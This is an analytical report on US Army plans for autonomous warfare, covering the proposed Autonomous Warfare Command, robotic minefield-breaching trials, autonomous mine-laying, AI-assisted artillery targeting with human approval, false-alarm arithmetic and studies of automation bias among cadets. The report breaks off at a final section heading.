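Under section 161 of Title 10 of the US Code, the president can establish a combatant command himself but must notify Congress within 60 days, according to Greenberg Traurig, although news reports have often said that only Congress can create this one. President Trump re-established U.S. Space Command in 2019. A four-star commander needs Senate confirmation, and the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth described may need a new law. The command could exist without those powers, but it would depend on the services for equipment. West and Strasiser write that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

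The Senate Armed Services Committee had proposed its own version, a U.S. Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, before Hegseth's speech. Section 917 of its defence policy bill for fiscal year 2027, which the committee approved in June, would allow the Pentagon to create the command but not require it to, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. The command would have its own budget line, a subordinate command in each service, dedicated careers and authority over operational tests, but less power to buy equipment than Hegseth wants. Congressional officials said Ukraine's separate drone force partly inspired the idea.

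The House bill has no such provision. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reported that the House passed the bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, eight days after the Senate failed to open debate on its own bill. In late November the leaders of the two armed services committees were still negotiating a final text. In early December Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the head of the House committee had indicated that the new command could face difficulties.

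The command's funding is just as uncertain. The administration asked for about $54 billion for the Pentagon group that is meant to help launch it. The request went into a reconciliation bill, which the Senate can pass by simple majority, rather than the regular budget. By late November the bill no longer had a realistic chance of passing, with Democrats due to take control of both chambers in January. Senate appropriators have offered the group an additional $3 billion through the regular budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Even if that money survives, it is a small fraction of the $54 billion request.

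### A separate command or machines in every unit?

Supporters of a separate command argue that the services have bought drones slowly and piecemeal. They say a four-star commander with a budget could buy in bulk, impose common standards and give specialists a career. The commander would also have no fleet of crewed vehicles whose funding needed protecting. If cheap machines threaten expensive ones, a service that has spent decades on tanks or ships has a reason to fund the cheap ones slowly. The Army programmes cancelled over the past 20 years partly support this argument, though their trouble came mostly from cost and changing requirements.

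Mark Cancian, a senior adviser at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, accepts the need for speed but doubts that a new command is the right way to achieve it. He told Defense One, in remarks that The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth's Big Project* repeated, that combatant commands normally operate forces. He would prefer something like the Missile Defense Agency, which has a large budget, develops systems and hands them to the services. Letting the new command run drone operations for everyone would be "a very bad idea", he said, because drones have to work closely with the troops around them. John Ferrari, a retired two-star general, said of Hegseth and the officials who appeared with him at an October conference, "There's nobody on that stage that actually knows how to build anything like this." He granted that they had at least set a direction.

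West and Strasiser have tried to answer the first concern. In a letter of 19 October, they wrote that the new model "must strengthen the Services" and let each regional commander choose a mix of machines, according to MeriTalk. Under Hegseth's memorandum, the command would likewise support regional commanders by integrating forces that the services provide. Neither document includes an order for the command to take over drone operations, so Cancian's strongest objection is to something the Pentagon has neither proposed nor ruled out.

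There is a strong case for embedding the machines in the units that use them for all three of the Army's packages. Robots that open a lane have to coordinate with the artillery that suppresses the defenders and the tanks that drive through, and one commander on the spot controls that timing. Supply robots go where a brigade's own logistics officers send them. A central headquarters is more useful before the battle, when it can buy robots, agree on radio standards and train specialists.

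### Who answers to whom

The published orders leave gaps in the chain of responsibility at almost every level. Gibbs's office opened under the Army's acquisition executive for aviation. In May the Army decided to move it under the executive for layered protection and integration, as Smith reported in *Army Realigns Autonomy Office in Acquisition Reshuffle* (2026). Telle then ordered a third executive, this one for autonomy, but neither he nor the Army's press release specified whether the office would move again.

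FASCOM's place in the chain of command is also unclear. The command it replaces reported to the Transformation and Training Command, created in 2025, and Telle did not say how FASCOM will relate to it. He did not connect FASCOM to the Autonomous Warfare Command either. Myers and Tucker report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that Hegseth has since said each service will set up a component command, and Myers describes FASCOM as the Army's component in *Army converts Futures and Concepts Command to Futures and Autonomy Command* (2026). A component normally supplies forces to the combatant command above it, but FASCOM's published tasks are research, experiments and designing units.

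Overlapping authority to buy equipment could cause the most friction. Telle gave one Army executive sole authority over the Army's priority systems, while Hegseth has said the new command will be the Pentagon's main purchaser of autonomous technology. The executive and the command cannot both have the final say on which breaching robot to buy. If V Corps' breaching company performs well, the corps commander will want to keep it, FASCOM will want to copy it, and the Autonomous Warfare Command may count it among the forces the Army provides. When asked how FASCOM would relate to the other two commands and where the money for the changes would come from, Army spokesman Col. Marty Meiners said the Army had no information beyond its press release.

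## How does a breach by robots work, and what have trials shown?

The Army's breaching robots will have to do a job that US doctrine divides into five steps: suppress, obscure, secure, reduce and assault (SOSRA). *Engineer* (2014), a professional magazine for Army engineers, defines each step.

Suppressing means firing on the defenders so that they cannot use their weapons properly. Obscuring means putting smoke on their positions and between them and the planned lane. Securing means holding the obstacle with enough combat power to keep the enemy off it. Reducing means opening the lane with explosives, with machines such as ploughs, or by hand. In the assault, troops go through the lane and destroy the enemy on the far side.

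The commander splits the attackers into three groups. A support force suppresses the defenders, a breach force opens the lane, and an assault force goes through it. Planners work backwards, first deciding how big an assault force they need (Bajc, 2025, *Blocked and Bloodied*).

Each group moves only when certain conditions hold. *Engineer* recommends sending in the breach force once the fire and smoke are working, air defences are in position and medical teams can take casualties. The engineers who cut the lane wait until other troops control the site. The assault force waits until the engineers have reduced, proofed and marked the lane and the far side is secure. Mission autonomy software would have to recognise all these conditions. For example, it would need a sensor and a rule to determine when wind has thinned the smoke too much, which a platoon leader can judge by eye.

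Units still use this old method. According to the U.S. Army's *Breaking Through*, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment plans its breaches by the same five steps and takes part in at least eight training attacks a year on prepared defences.

### Why engineers die in the breach

The Army assumes that it could lose half the forces it assigns to a deliberate breach, according to Sampson's *The US Army goes into the breach — without soldiers* (2026). The attackers must pass through a gap a few metres wide, in a place the defender has chosen and can already hit. Sappers, the engineers who clear obstacles on foot, may have to throw a grappling hook over the wire and drag the wire away by hand.

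Commanders deal with this by starting more lanes than they need. Command Sgt. Maj. Corey Wilkens of the 20th Engineer Brigade said that a unit must start five lanes to be sure of finishing one, so a division that wants three lanes starts 15. The defender then has to spread his fire, and the attackers switch to whichever lane he neglects (Military Times' *How the Army plans to remove soldiers from the deadly breach* (2024)).

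Ukraine's counter-offensive of 2023 began with two breaches that went badly wrong. According to Bajc, a Ukrainian brigade sent a company-sized force to open a single lane near the village of Novodarivka, with no support force and only artillery to suppress the defenders. Wheeled vehicles bogged down behind the tracked ones, two Russian tanks opened fire from 800 metres, and the company lost every vehicle. A second company tried farther west, but in its hurry it did not proof the lane or stay inside it, and all its vehicles came to a halt.

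Smoke might have helped, but only 3 per cent of Ukrainian fire missions in the counter-offensive included any. Commanders preferred not to use it because it blocked the view from the drones that headquarters used to follow their own troops.

The Russians then made breaching harder by increasing the standard depth of a minefield from 120 metres to 500, stacking mines to wreck the clearing vehicles, and using artillery, rockets and drones to lay new mines in lanes the Ukrainians had already cleared.

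That depth would strain an American brigade too. Its main breaching tool is the line charge, and Bajc calculates that one lane through 500 metres takes six of them. An armoured brigade's engineer battalion can bring 18 on its breaching vehicles and trailers, enough for three full lanes. Wilkens wants five lanes started for one to succeed. Lanes that fail early would use fewer charges, but the battalion would still have few to spare.

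If the vehicles at Novodarivka had been uncrewed, fewer people would have died, but the lanes would still have failed because the brigade had underestimated the minefield, mixed vehicles that could not follow one another and left out the support force. A brigade using robots could make the same mistakes. However, a commander can accept losing robots and try again, which is important when four out of five lanes may fail.

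Crewed units have also performed poorly at breaching in training. An old U.S. Army article reports that 72 per cent of breach efforts fell below standard in a review of 47 training battles from fiscal year 1988.

### The same steps with machines

The table shows how recent American trials used machines for the five steps. The last column gives the condition that doctrine requires before the next step can begin.

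| Step | Machines used in trials | What a person decides | What the next step waits for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress | Attack drones, some launched from a larger carrier drone | Which positions to strike | Fire is keeping the defenders down |
| Obscure | Small drone with smoke canisters | Where and when to lay smoke | Smoke hides the crossing point |
| Secure | Gun turret on a truck, against drones only | Whether the turret fires | Friendly forces control the site |
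| Reduce | Drones against wire, ground robots and self-driving trucks against mines | Where the lane goes and when to open it | The lane is open, proofed and marked |
| Assault | None, infantry go in on foot | When to send them | |

Securing is the hardest step to hand over to robots because it means holding ground. A turret can shoot down a drone above the crossing point, but it can't stop an enemy squad from returning to the trench beside it.

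Before the breach, someone has to find the mines. At a trial in December 2023, recognition software marked possible mines in the sensor feed and a soldier only had to confirm them, so nobody had to watch the screen constantly (Lafontaine (2024), in *C5ISR Center modernizes Army's countermine mission at Sandhills Project*).

Cameras have limits that better software will not remove. Some Ukrainian drone operators had success finding mines on the surface, but Bajc writes that they could not identify buried or stacked mines, mines in non-metallic cases, or mines among metal debris. Thermal cameras also failed at times of day when a mine and the surrounding soil are equally warm. The Ukrainians bought drones with ground-penetrating radar, which helped somewhat.

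### The breach at Fort Polk, April 2026

Col. Ryan Bell, who commands the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, has given the fullest public account of a robotic breach. In April 2026 he took the brigade to the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where units fight a resident opposing force known as Geronimo. Near the end of the training, he told one company commander to breach a trench line with robots so thoroughly that the riflemen would meet no resistance.

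Bell described the result at a media roundtable in June, transcribed in Wright's *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (2026). The company first used a reconnaissance drone, which soldiers had modified to carry smaller attack drones, against jammers, electronic warfare sensors and other key targets. It then sent 25 one-way attack drones, which the division builds, against bunkers, machine-gun nests and fighting positions. Another drone dropped smoke on the crossing point. Two more attack drones broke the wire, and two ground robots carried in explosive charges to clear the mines and the rest of the obstacle before the riflemen went in.

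Press accounts give the number of drones as 25 or 35, and both figures are sound. Breaking Defense's *How one US Army brigade is learning to sacrifice robots* (2026) gives no total, but its description of "five waves of five" after an opening strike by two drones on a carrier matches the figure of 25. The figure of 35 is Bell's total for the whole breach, from the roundtable. Army Times' *101st soldiers use drones to drop grappling hooks, breach razor wire* (2026) and DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026) both quote it.

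Bell and Breaking Defense describe about 31 drones in total: the 25, two on the carrier, two for the wire, the carrier itself and the smoke drone. Bell may have used extra carriers or smoke drones, or counted the ground robots. The accounts also differ on the smoke. Breaking Defense says some of the five waves dropped it, which would leave fewer than 25 drones for the attack.

Bell said that the whole breach cost less than "three 155mm artillery barrages". He didn't give the price of a shell or the number of shells in a barrage, so nobody can check the claim. The attack drones cost about $750 each without extras such as night vision, so 29 of them would cost roughly $22,000. The carrier and the ground robots cost more, and Bell did not say whether he had included them. A barrage also does a different job from a breach, since it can suppress a trench but can't be relied on to open a lane to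 it.

Supply is probably a tighter limit than price. The brigade brought 228 one-way attack drones for the whole rotation, and a breach like this one uses about an eighth of them. A trained soldier can build perhaps two a day. If a brigade had to start five lanes against a single trench line, with a separate set of drones for each lane, it would need about 175 drones of all types.

Labour is another limit. Each drone had its own operator, so a wave of five took five soldiers. The brigade tried giving one soldier three drones in a separate exercise at Fort Polk, and Bell told Breaking Defense that this "didn't work that well". About a month later, in Montana, one operator managed five. Bell also wanted sturdier ground robots that would not get stuck on rough terrain.

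Bell called the breach a success, and it did show that a company can use machines to carry out the steps in order. But it took place in a live-fire exercise against targets that could not move, hide or bring up a reserve. None of the accounts mentions live jamming during the breach. The riflemen crossed on foot, and Bell did not describe anyone checking for leftover mines or any vehicle driving through.

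An attempt earlier in the same rotation was closer to a real test because it faced a thinking opponent. Geronimo used its own robots to try to breach Bell's defences. An electronic warfare system on one of Bell's trucks picked up their radio signals and showed where Geronimo was dropping the robots off. The defence held, but Bell mentioned this only in passing and did not say how many robots Geronimo had, so one can't conclude that robotic breaches fail.

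### Project Sandhills

The 20th Engineer Brigade at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, has worked on robotic breaching longer than any other group described here. Its Sandhills Project began in late 2022, according to Biesecker of Defense Daily, after the commander of the XVIII Airborne Corps asked for a way to keep soldiers out of the breach. The brigade looks for equipment it could use now, often by adapting commercial products. The project's version numbers don't follow date order. Soldiers were testing a "Sandhills Project 3.0" in July 2024, according to DVIDS, two years before the current version, 2.0.

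In August 2024 the project fired a line charge from an uncrewed M113, a Vietnam-era armoured carrier, at the National Training Center in California. Defense One's *Tomorrow’s soldiers may breach minefields with robots made from decades-old APCs* (2024) reported that the line was about as long as a football field and that its blast cleared a lane eight yards wide. The driving software came from a three-person company that had first used it in a street sweeper. The company's chief executive said a conversion could cost as little as $50,000 if the Army bought thousands.

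Maj. Steven Calhoun, who ran the project, said that other radios sometimes drowned out the control signals in its experiments, even without enemy jamming. Mechanical faults were also harder to fix because nobody was aboard to notice them. He said his team had talked to "a lot of snake-oil salesmen" promoting other ways to find buried mines, but it found that low-flying drones with ground-penetrating radar worked best.

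The project's next vehicle, the Lancer, was a converted utility buggy with no protection against drones. The United States sent it to Ukraine in 2025. "We have to have a counter UAS system to protect the vehicle," Wilkens concluded afterwards, in an interview reported in Roaten's *US Army to experiment with C-UAS for autonomous breaching vehicles*.

Version 2.0 addresses that with four Ford F-250 pickup trucks that run self-driving software from Forterra. Two of the trucks carry a shotgun turret called Edda. In April 2026 the 10th Mountain Division used one of the trucks to fire a line charge at a simulated minefield at Fort Drum, New York, during an exercise with artillery and mortars, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Army tests autonomous SLICE mine-breaching system*. In June the brigade held a separate event on securing the data links the machines need (Hernandez (2026), in *20th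 Engineer Brigade Sandhills Project*).

The main trial ran at Fort Bragg from 17 to 28 August. Soldiers drew routes on a screen and sent the trucks down a breaching lane, where one truck fired a rocket-assisted line charge. Small drones searched for mines, and others flew out of a container to scout and to attack the defences. In *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield*, Allums (2026) calls the clearing successful.

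In Axios' *At Fort Bragg, a jam session for a "new era of warfare"* (2026), a reporter describes watching the turret destroy two flying targets and feeling the line charge go off. So the parts work, at least on a range with the manufacturers' staff present. But neither Axios nor Allums reports how many mines the drones found or missed, how many false alarms there were, or what condition the lane was in afterwards. Two targets are far too few to estimate how often the turret would miss.

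The turret guards the truck as it nears the minefield, according to Defense Daily's *Army Begins Assessing Counter-Drone Technology To Aid Countermine Efforts*. It detects drones by sound and sight and tracks them by itself, but a person must authorise the shot. The maker gives its range as 10 to 100 metres. A drone at 100 kilometres an hour covers that distance in a little over three seconds, so the soldier must either be watching already or approve the engagement before the drone gets close. That is feasible with one drone but would be much harder with several coming from different directions at once, and the published accounts don't describe such an attack.

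They also don't describe enemy jamming or an opponent who changed his defences in response. The brigade planned to take the equipment to a combined arms exercise at the National Training Center in autumn 2026, which would be a better place to look for both.

### The Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability

Sandhills is an experiment run by engineers in the field. In July the Army picked four companies for the Engineer Autonomous Breaching Capability, which is meant to end in a production decision. The two efforts overlap, since Forterra equips the Sandhills trucks and Overland AI's earlier breaching experiment was part of Sandhills.

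The requirement is harder than anything in the trials so far. The prototypes must breach minefields and complex obstacles while the enemy watches and shoots, under what John calls "beyond-line-of-sight autonomous control". Orders to a robot with no direct radio path have to go through a relay, and the enemy can attack the relay as well as the robot. The alternative is to let the robot do more on its own when the link drops. How much the four companies would rely on each approach is not public.

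The Army planned demonstrations before the unit test in early 2027, but Military Times reported no results in its mid-October 2026 account of the programme. For now, the selection shows only that the Army found four proposals promising.

Once the unit gets the machines, the most useful figure it could record is the share of started lanes that it finishes, which the Army could compare with Wilkens's one in five. A related question, from an article in War on the Rocks, is how many breaching vehicles an attacker can lose in the first action before the plan stalls. Planners of the V Corps breaching company could also use the answer to work out how many robots it needs.

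### Why a missed mine matters more than a slow robot

A line charge does not clear everything in its path. In the 1991 Gulf War, line charges left about a quarter of the mines intact, according to a US Marine Corps study that Bajc cites. Doctrine therefore calls for engineers to proof a lane before the assault force uses it.

Suppose that 12 mines lie in the path of a lane and the charge leaves three. A robot then goes over the lane and finds each leftover mine with a probability of 90 per cent, which sounds respectable. The chance that it finds all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. More than a quarter of such lanes would still contain a live mine after the robot had reported them clear. At 99 per cent per mine, the figure falls to about 3 per cent. (The detection rates are invented for the example, because the accounts of these trials give no real ones.)

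If the robot finds every mine but finishes 20 minutes late, the tanks wait behind a hill and the gunners use more smoke and ammunition. The commander can see the delay and may switch to another lane. If the robot misses a mine, the commander gets no such warning before the first tank hits it. That tank then blocks the lane and leaves the vehicles behind it stopped in the open, much as happened at Novodarivka.

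Checking a lane slowly can also give the enemy time to mine it again. Bajc reports that a Russian platoon with three minelaying vehicles can lay 624 mines across 1,200 metres in 26 minutes. A robot that takes half an hour to check a lane may therefore certify ground that the enemy has re-mined behind it, so some lanes will need proofing twice.

There doesn't seem to be a published percentage of mines that must be cleared from a lane. *Engineer* and Bajc both describe a procedure in which someone reduces, proofs and marks the lane. With crewed equipment, the proof is partly physical because a tank pushes a plough or heavy roller down the whole lane, though a roller lasts for only four to six mines. A light robot offers weaker proof because it may roll over an anti-tank mine without setting it off. If robots are to do the proofing, the Army will need to decide how many missed mines it can accept,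 then test enough lanes to measure how often the robots miss them.

The Army's Autonomous Breaching System is a research project in which drones find mines and destroy them one at a time. Richardson (2026), in *Autonomous Breaching System will surpass legacy systems to enhance breaching operations*, presents it as a possible replacement for line charges and rollers. A unit would not need to fire a whole line charge to deal with a single mine. But the drones can destroy only the mines they find, whereas a line charge also destroys many that nobody has spotted. Richardson's article, which comes from the Army centre developing the system, gives no detection rate.

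### Robots that lay minefields

Engineers also build obstacles, and the Army is automating that work too. Its decades-old Volcano dispenser can scatter up to 960 mines over about 32 acres from the back of a vehicle. In May 2026, at Camp Grayling in Michigan, soldiers tested it on a driverless truck. They first fired inert canisters by remote control. The system then laid two minefields at the same time without human help, according to Sampson (2026), in *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying*. The United States and Britain developed the system together, and Forterra fitted the dispenser to the truck. Forterra says its Sandhills 2.0 contract also covers "terrain shaping", the military's term for this kind of work.

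Laying mines is probably easier for a self-driving truck than clearing them. An army usually lays them on ground it still holds, often before the enemy arrives, and the truck doesn't have to find anything hidden. Trees can still get in the way. Wilkens said in 2024 that they were causing trouble for soldiers using another mine-scattering system, which is designed to spread 700 mines over more than 3,200 feet.

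The serious risk comes after the mines are laid, when friendly troops have to cross or clear the same ground. The driverless Volcano records where it has laid its mines and uploads the location to the Army's shared battlefield map. This record also matters under the law on mines. An error of 50 metres could send a friendly convoy into its own side's minefield. Sampson does not say how accurate the record was at Camp Grayling. The canisters were inert, so the trial tested the driving and dispensing rather than the mines. The Army planned more realistic tests for late July.

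## How do machines find targets for artillery, and where does a person decide?

Artillery has to suppress the defenders before robots can open a lane, and the Army wants its fires package to find the targets.

At present, several teams handle a target before a howitzer fires at it, according to Breaking Defense's *In NGC2 first, Army uses beta artillery data tool in howitzer strike* (2025), a report from the 4th Infantry Division's base at Fort Carson, Colorado. The division's strike cell vets the target, largely by hand. The cell that manages the airspace then chooses the type of weapon. If it chooses artillery, a third team picks the unit with the best position and the most shells, and the fire direction cell passes the mission to the gun. Each handover takes time but gives somebody a chance to notice a mistake.

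These teams rely on the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), which entered service in 1995. The Army plans to replace it with the Artillery Execution Suite (AXS), an application within its new command software, Next Generation Command and Control.

People use "autonomous fires" for three different things. A self-driving launcher lets its crew work outside the vehicle. Recognition software proposes targets to a person who decides. Some munitions select a target after launch, without a person approving that specific target. An army can adopt any one of these without the other two.

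### One tank, from drone to gun

Suppose an enemy tank is under trees, a kilometre from a small drone. Today, a soldier flies the drone. Under the Army's plan, drones and ground robots would do more of the searching themselves.

Software then has to recognise the tank in the video. The 4th Infantry Division tried this in November 2025 at the Ivy Sting 2 exercise. Its commander, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, described the trial at a roundtable transcribed in the U.S. Army's *Next Generation Command and Control* (2025). Soldiers had spent a week training the software on "hulks", the old vehicles that gunners shoot at on the range. The software then identified one of them as a tank, which generated a fire mission. There was only one target and the soldiers knew roughly where it was, so the exercise tested the connection from drone to gun but is weak evidence that the software would recognise a camouflaged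 tank it had never seen. Ellis wants to add more targets and have the software tell them apart.

Gunners also need the target's position. In trials in February and March 2026, Army drone operators used ordinary cameras and software called OpenAthena to locate objects for simulated calls for fire, according to Unmanned Systems Technology (2026), a trade site. The software uses terrain raycasting, which follows a line from the camera through the object in the picture until it meets the ground on a digital map. Small errors matter more when the camera views the object at a slant. If the drone is 100 metres up and a tank is a kilometre away on flat ground, an error of half a degree in the camera's tilt moves the estimated position by almost 100 metres. The same error moves it by less than a metre if the drone is directly overhead. A soldier who has time can reduce the error by flying the drone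 closer or comparing the picture with landmarks on the map.

Drafting the call for fire is easier to automate. In 2024 the 101st Airborne Division had a program that wrote one for a soldier to approve or reject, according to Air Force Times' *How in house tech and soldier tinkering is changing the Army* (2024). A Pennsylvania battalion commander told the National Guard that another program, Project Shrike, reduced the task to "mere seconds". That time isn't comparable with the Army's standard of five to eight minutes for a traditional mission, which covers everything from identifying the target to landing the first rounds. The person reviewing the draft can check the target's description and whether its grid reference is close to friendly troops.

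Next, the fire-control system helps match the target to a weapon. In February 2026, in Hawaii, the 25th Infantry Division sent targeting data from several sensors into AXS, which its fire direction centre used to calculate the firing data and send it to the guns. People still chose the weapon. In *Two divisions team up to transform the Army* (Bailey, 2026), a sergeant major said the process was "taking out the element of human error" because nobody had to retype the data. This prevents typing mistakes, but a wrong grid reference still reaches the gun, and fewer people along the way might question it.

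Somebody must also make sure that the shell will not hit a friendly drone or helicopter. At Ivy Sting 2, the new tools for clearing airspace were not yet connected to AXS, but avoiding friendly aircraft was not much of a problem because the division controlled the airspace over its range. The Mission Autonomy office's U.S. Army slides show target data going to AFATDS, the system that AXS will replace, so the fires package may have to work with both during the changeover.

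A person approves the mission. At Ivy Mass, the 4th Infantry Division's large exercise in May 2026, that person was the fire support officer, who sent missions to the guns and could follow each one from beginning to end (Bailey and Walker, 2026, *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale*). When a reporter asked Ellis in November whether people always looked at the target before the decision to fire, he said "Yep", then added, "Today we're still early on." He expected software to sort through more of the video as the number of feeds grew, but didn't say that people would stop looking.

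Nobody can recall a howitzer shell once it has been fired, but an operator with a working data link may be able to abort a loitering munition's attack until its final dive. After a strike, a drone inspects the damage, and the 101st's program could draft a second mission if the target seemed to have survived. The soldier who reviews that draft should also recheck the original identification, because a second strike on a tractor mistaken for a tank would repeat the error.

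### What the division's trials have shown

At Ivy Sting 1 on 15 September 2025, the 4th Infantry Division hit one target using AFATDS and another using AXS. Breaking Defense reported that in rehearsals a few days earlier, soldiers had spent more than two hours fixing a problem with how AFATDS, the older system, counts days. AXS was online before the gun crew had finished digging in the howitzer. The comparison is encouraging, but it is better evidence of the old software's faults than of how quickly anyone can find a target.

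By February 2026 an Army howitzer could fire at a target using Marine Corps data, which Breaking Defense (2026) described as historically very difficult. Ivy Mass then brought in two brigades, a live opponent and a team that attacked the network by hacking and jamming.

The biggest test was Project Convergence Capstone 6, held at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026 with thousands of troops. Ellis said the shared picture of friendly and suspected enemy positions worked best, helping him direct fire and move units faster. Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) reported that some soldiers had trouble with connections and overheating equipment. Ellis's overall verdict, in the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), was "functional but not optimized". The Army still declared the software ready for wider use, starting with the headquarters of I Corps.

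The Army says the software has shortened the time from finding a target to striking it, but doesn't give a figure in its reports on these trials. Ellis had no measurement when asked in November. An I Corps officer claimed "approximately seven seconds from detection to decision" in Marshall (2026), *I Corps Validates Multi-Domain Fires During Operation Courage Lethality*, but he was talking about defending a base against aerial threats, not finding tanks for the artillery.

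### Launchers without crews

The Army has worked on an uncrewed rocket launcher since February 2020. It first wanted to find out whether soldiers could remotely drive and fire a HIMARS, its truck-mounted rocket launcher, according to the U.S. Army's *Army developing new iterations of autonomous missile launcher*. In June 2021, a prototype and a crewed HIMARS together fired seven missiles in three simulated missions at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, Sterenfeld (2021) reported in *Army holds live-fire test of robot missile launcher*.

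A later prototype fired six practice rockets at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona, in April 2024, three of them in quick succession during the main demonstration. Soldiers could steer it remotely, give it a series of waypoints or have it drive in a convoy, according to *Thickening the Force* (Southerland, 2024). The uncrewed vehicle then turned to the required direction and took its firing commands from a remote gunner, and it did not select targets itself.

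The same division of labour applied to DeepFires, a launcher that artillerymen from Fort Sill tried at Fort Irwin in July 2026. A small crew in a command vehicle directed the launcher and a robotic ammunition carrier. The crew should be kilometres away if the enemy finds the launcher. Tactical decisions "remain entirely in the hands of the crew", according to DVIDS's *75th Field Artillery Brigade Leads Continuous Transformation at Project Convergence*. The article does not mention a live firing. The plan is for one command vehicle to control up to four launchers and several ammunition carriers, so each crew would have more missions to supervise.

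Soldiers are also working out procedures for an uncrewed launcher before they have the final machine. In June 2026 the Kansas National Guard used ordinary HIMARS trucks as stand-ins and kept its fire direction centre connected while the centre was moving, according to DVIDS's *Kansas Rockets and AvMC Demonstrate Fire Direction on the Move* (2026).

The current programme, the Common Autonomous Multi-Domain Launcher, is still at an early stage. On 21 August 2026 the Army announced an agreement worth up to $33.4 million with the Georgia Tech Research Institute to integrate the launcher's separately built parts. The U.S. Army's *Army selects Georgia Tech Research Institute as Weapon Systems Integrator* (2026) states that the project "does not constitute a production decision". The work should take about 36 months, until around August 2029, which is almost a year after the Army's deadline for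 fielding autonomous fires. Some prototypes could arrive sooner, or the Army could field a different launcher.

The Army has not said which launcher I Corps will use in its autonomous fires battery. Because the corps headquarters is due to receive the new command software next, the battery may be the first unit to combine uncrewed launchers with software that proposes targets. The launchers would speed up the last steps between finding a target and firing on it, so human approval would account for a larger share of any remaining delay.

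### A thousand objects and twenty vehicles

The Army has not published error rates for the software, so this example uses invented figures to illustrate how accurate it would have to be. Suppose drones photograph 1,000 objects, 20 of which are enemy vehicles. The software detects 95 per cent of the enemy vehicles and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the other objects.

The system correctly nominates 19 of the 20 enemy vehicles. It also wrongly nominates 2 per cent of the other 980 objects, which is about 20. Roughly half of its nominations are therefore wrong, despite the low error rate, because harmless objects outnumber enemy vehicles by 49 to one.

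| Enemy vehicles in 1,000 objects | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True nominations | False nominations | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 2% | 19 | About 20 | 49% |
| 20 | 99% | 2% | About 20 | About 20 | 50% |
| 20 | 95% | 0.2% | 19 | About 2 | 91% |
| 2 | 95% | 2% | About 2 | About 20 | 9% |

Reducing false alarms improves the result far more than better detection, which hardly changes it. As the last row shows, software that performs well against a tank battalion will produce mostly false nominations in an area the enemy has nearly left. A commander therefore cannot tell from the detection rate alone how far to trust a nomination.

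The software still helps by reducing 1,000 objects to 39. Joseph Welch, the official leading the command software effort, told the November roundtable that soldiers could reject false targets quickly because they no longer had to search everywhere. But reviewing 39 nominations at 30 seconds each takes almost 20 minutes. An approver could review only 10 to 16 in the five to eight minutes that the Army allows for a whole mission, and that would leave no time for the guns to fire. An approver who catches nine out of ten false nominations would also still approve two false ones.

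Even that may be optimistic, because the tractor under a net that fooled the software may also fool a person looking at the same picture. A heat image, a radio signal or a report from soldiers nearby would be a better check because it is less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

Careless approval could also make the software worse. Welch said soldiers' responses to its recommendations would help train it. If a tired officer accepts a tractor as a tank, that mistake could enter the data developers use to improve recognition.

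### Do people trust the software too much?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. An approver with this bias would accept too many of the 20 false nominations. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, would lead the approver to reject real tanks because a machine had found them.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested for both in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails, with ten or seven seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds the cadet then received advice, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change the answer. The researchers varied at random whether the advice was right, and told the cadet whether the adviser had been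 through extensive testing or was still in training. The comparison group was 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022 for Horowitz and Kahn (2023).

Cadets changed their answers 6.5 per cent of the time, compared with 11.6 per cent for the public. (The paper's summary tables give higher rates, 14 and 23 per cent, but a similar ratio.) Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to the cadets. How well it had been tested mattered more, and they switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. Changing an answer can be the right thing to do, so the more relevant result for targeting is that cadets were less than half as likely as the public to trust mistaken automated advice (Defense One, 2026).

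The researchers suggest that military education helps, though they say they cannot prove it. Another explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. They got 77 per cent right in the practice rounds, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, so the public had more reason to take advice. The cadets were also earning a small course bonus for a survey that took about 12 minutes, which is very different from approving strikes after a night without sleep.

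Other evidence is mixed. A legal and political research team described by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. That suggests an aversion to relying on software, and the researcher who wrote the account argues that people often assert automation bias in targeting without evidence. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which is not specific to the military, counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts doing tasks from their own field. Many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

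So trained gunners may well resist bad advice better than the public does. But earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors when software was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the example above, cutting false nominations from 20 to two would be a large improvement, but an approver who has seen 19 correct nominations may be less likely to notice the two false ones.

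People can also die when a crew distrusts a system that is correct. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

### Weapons that select their own targets

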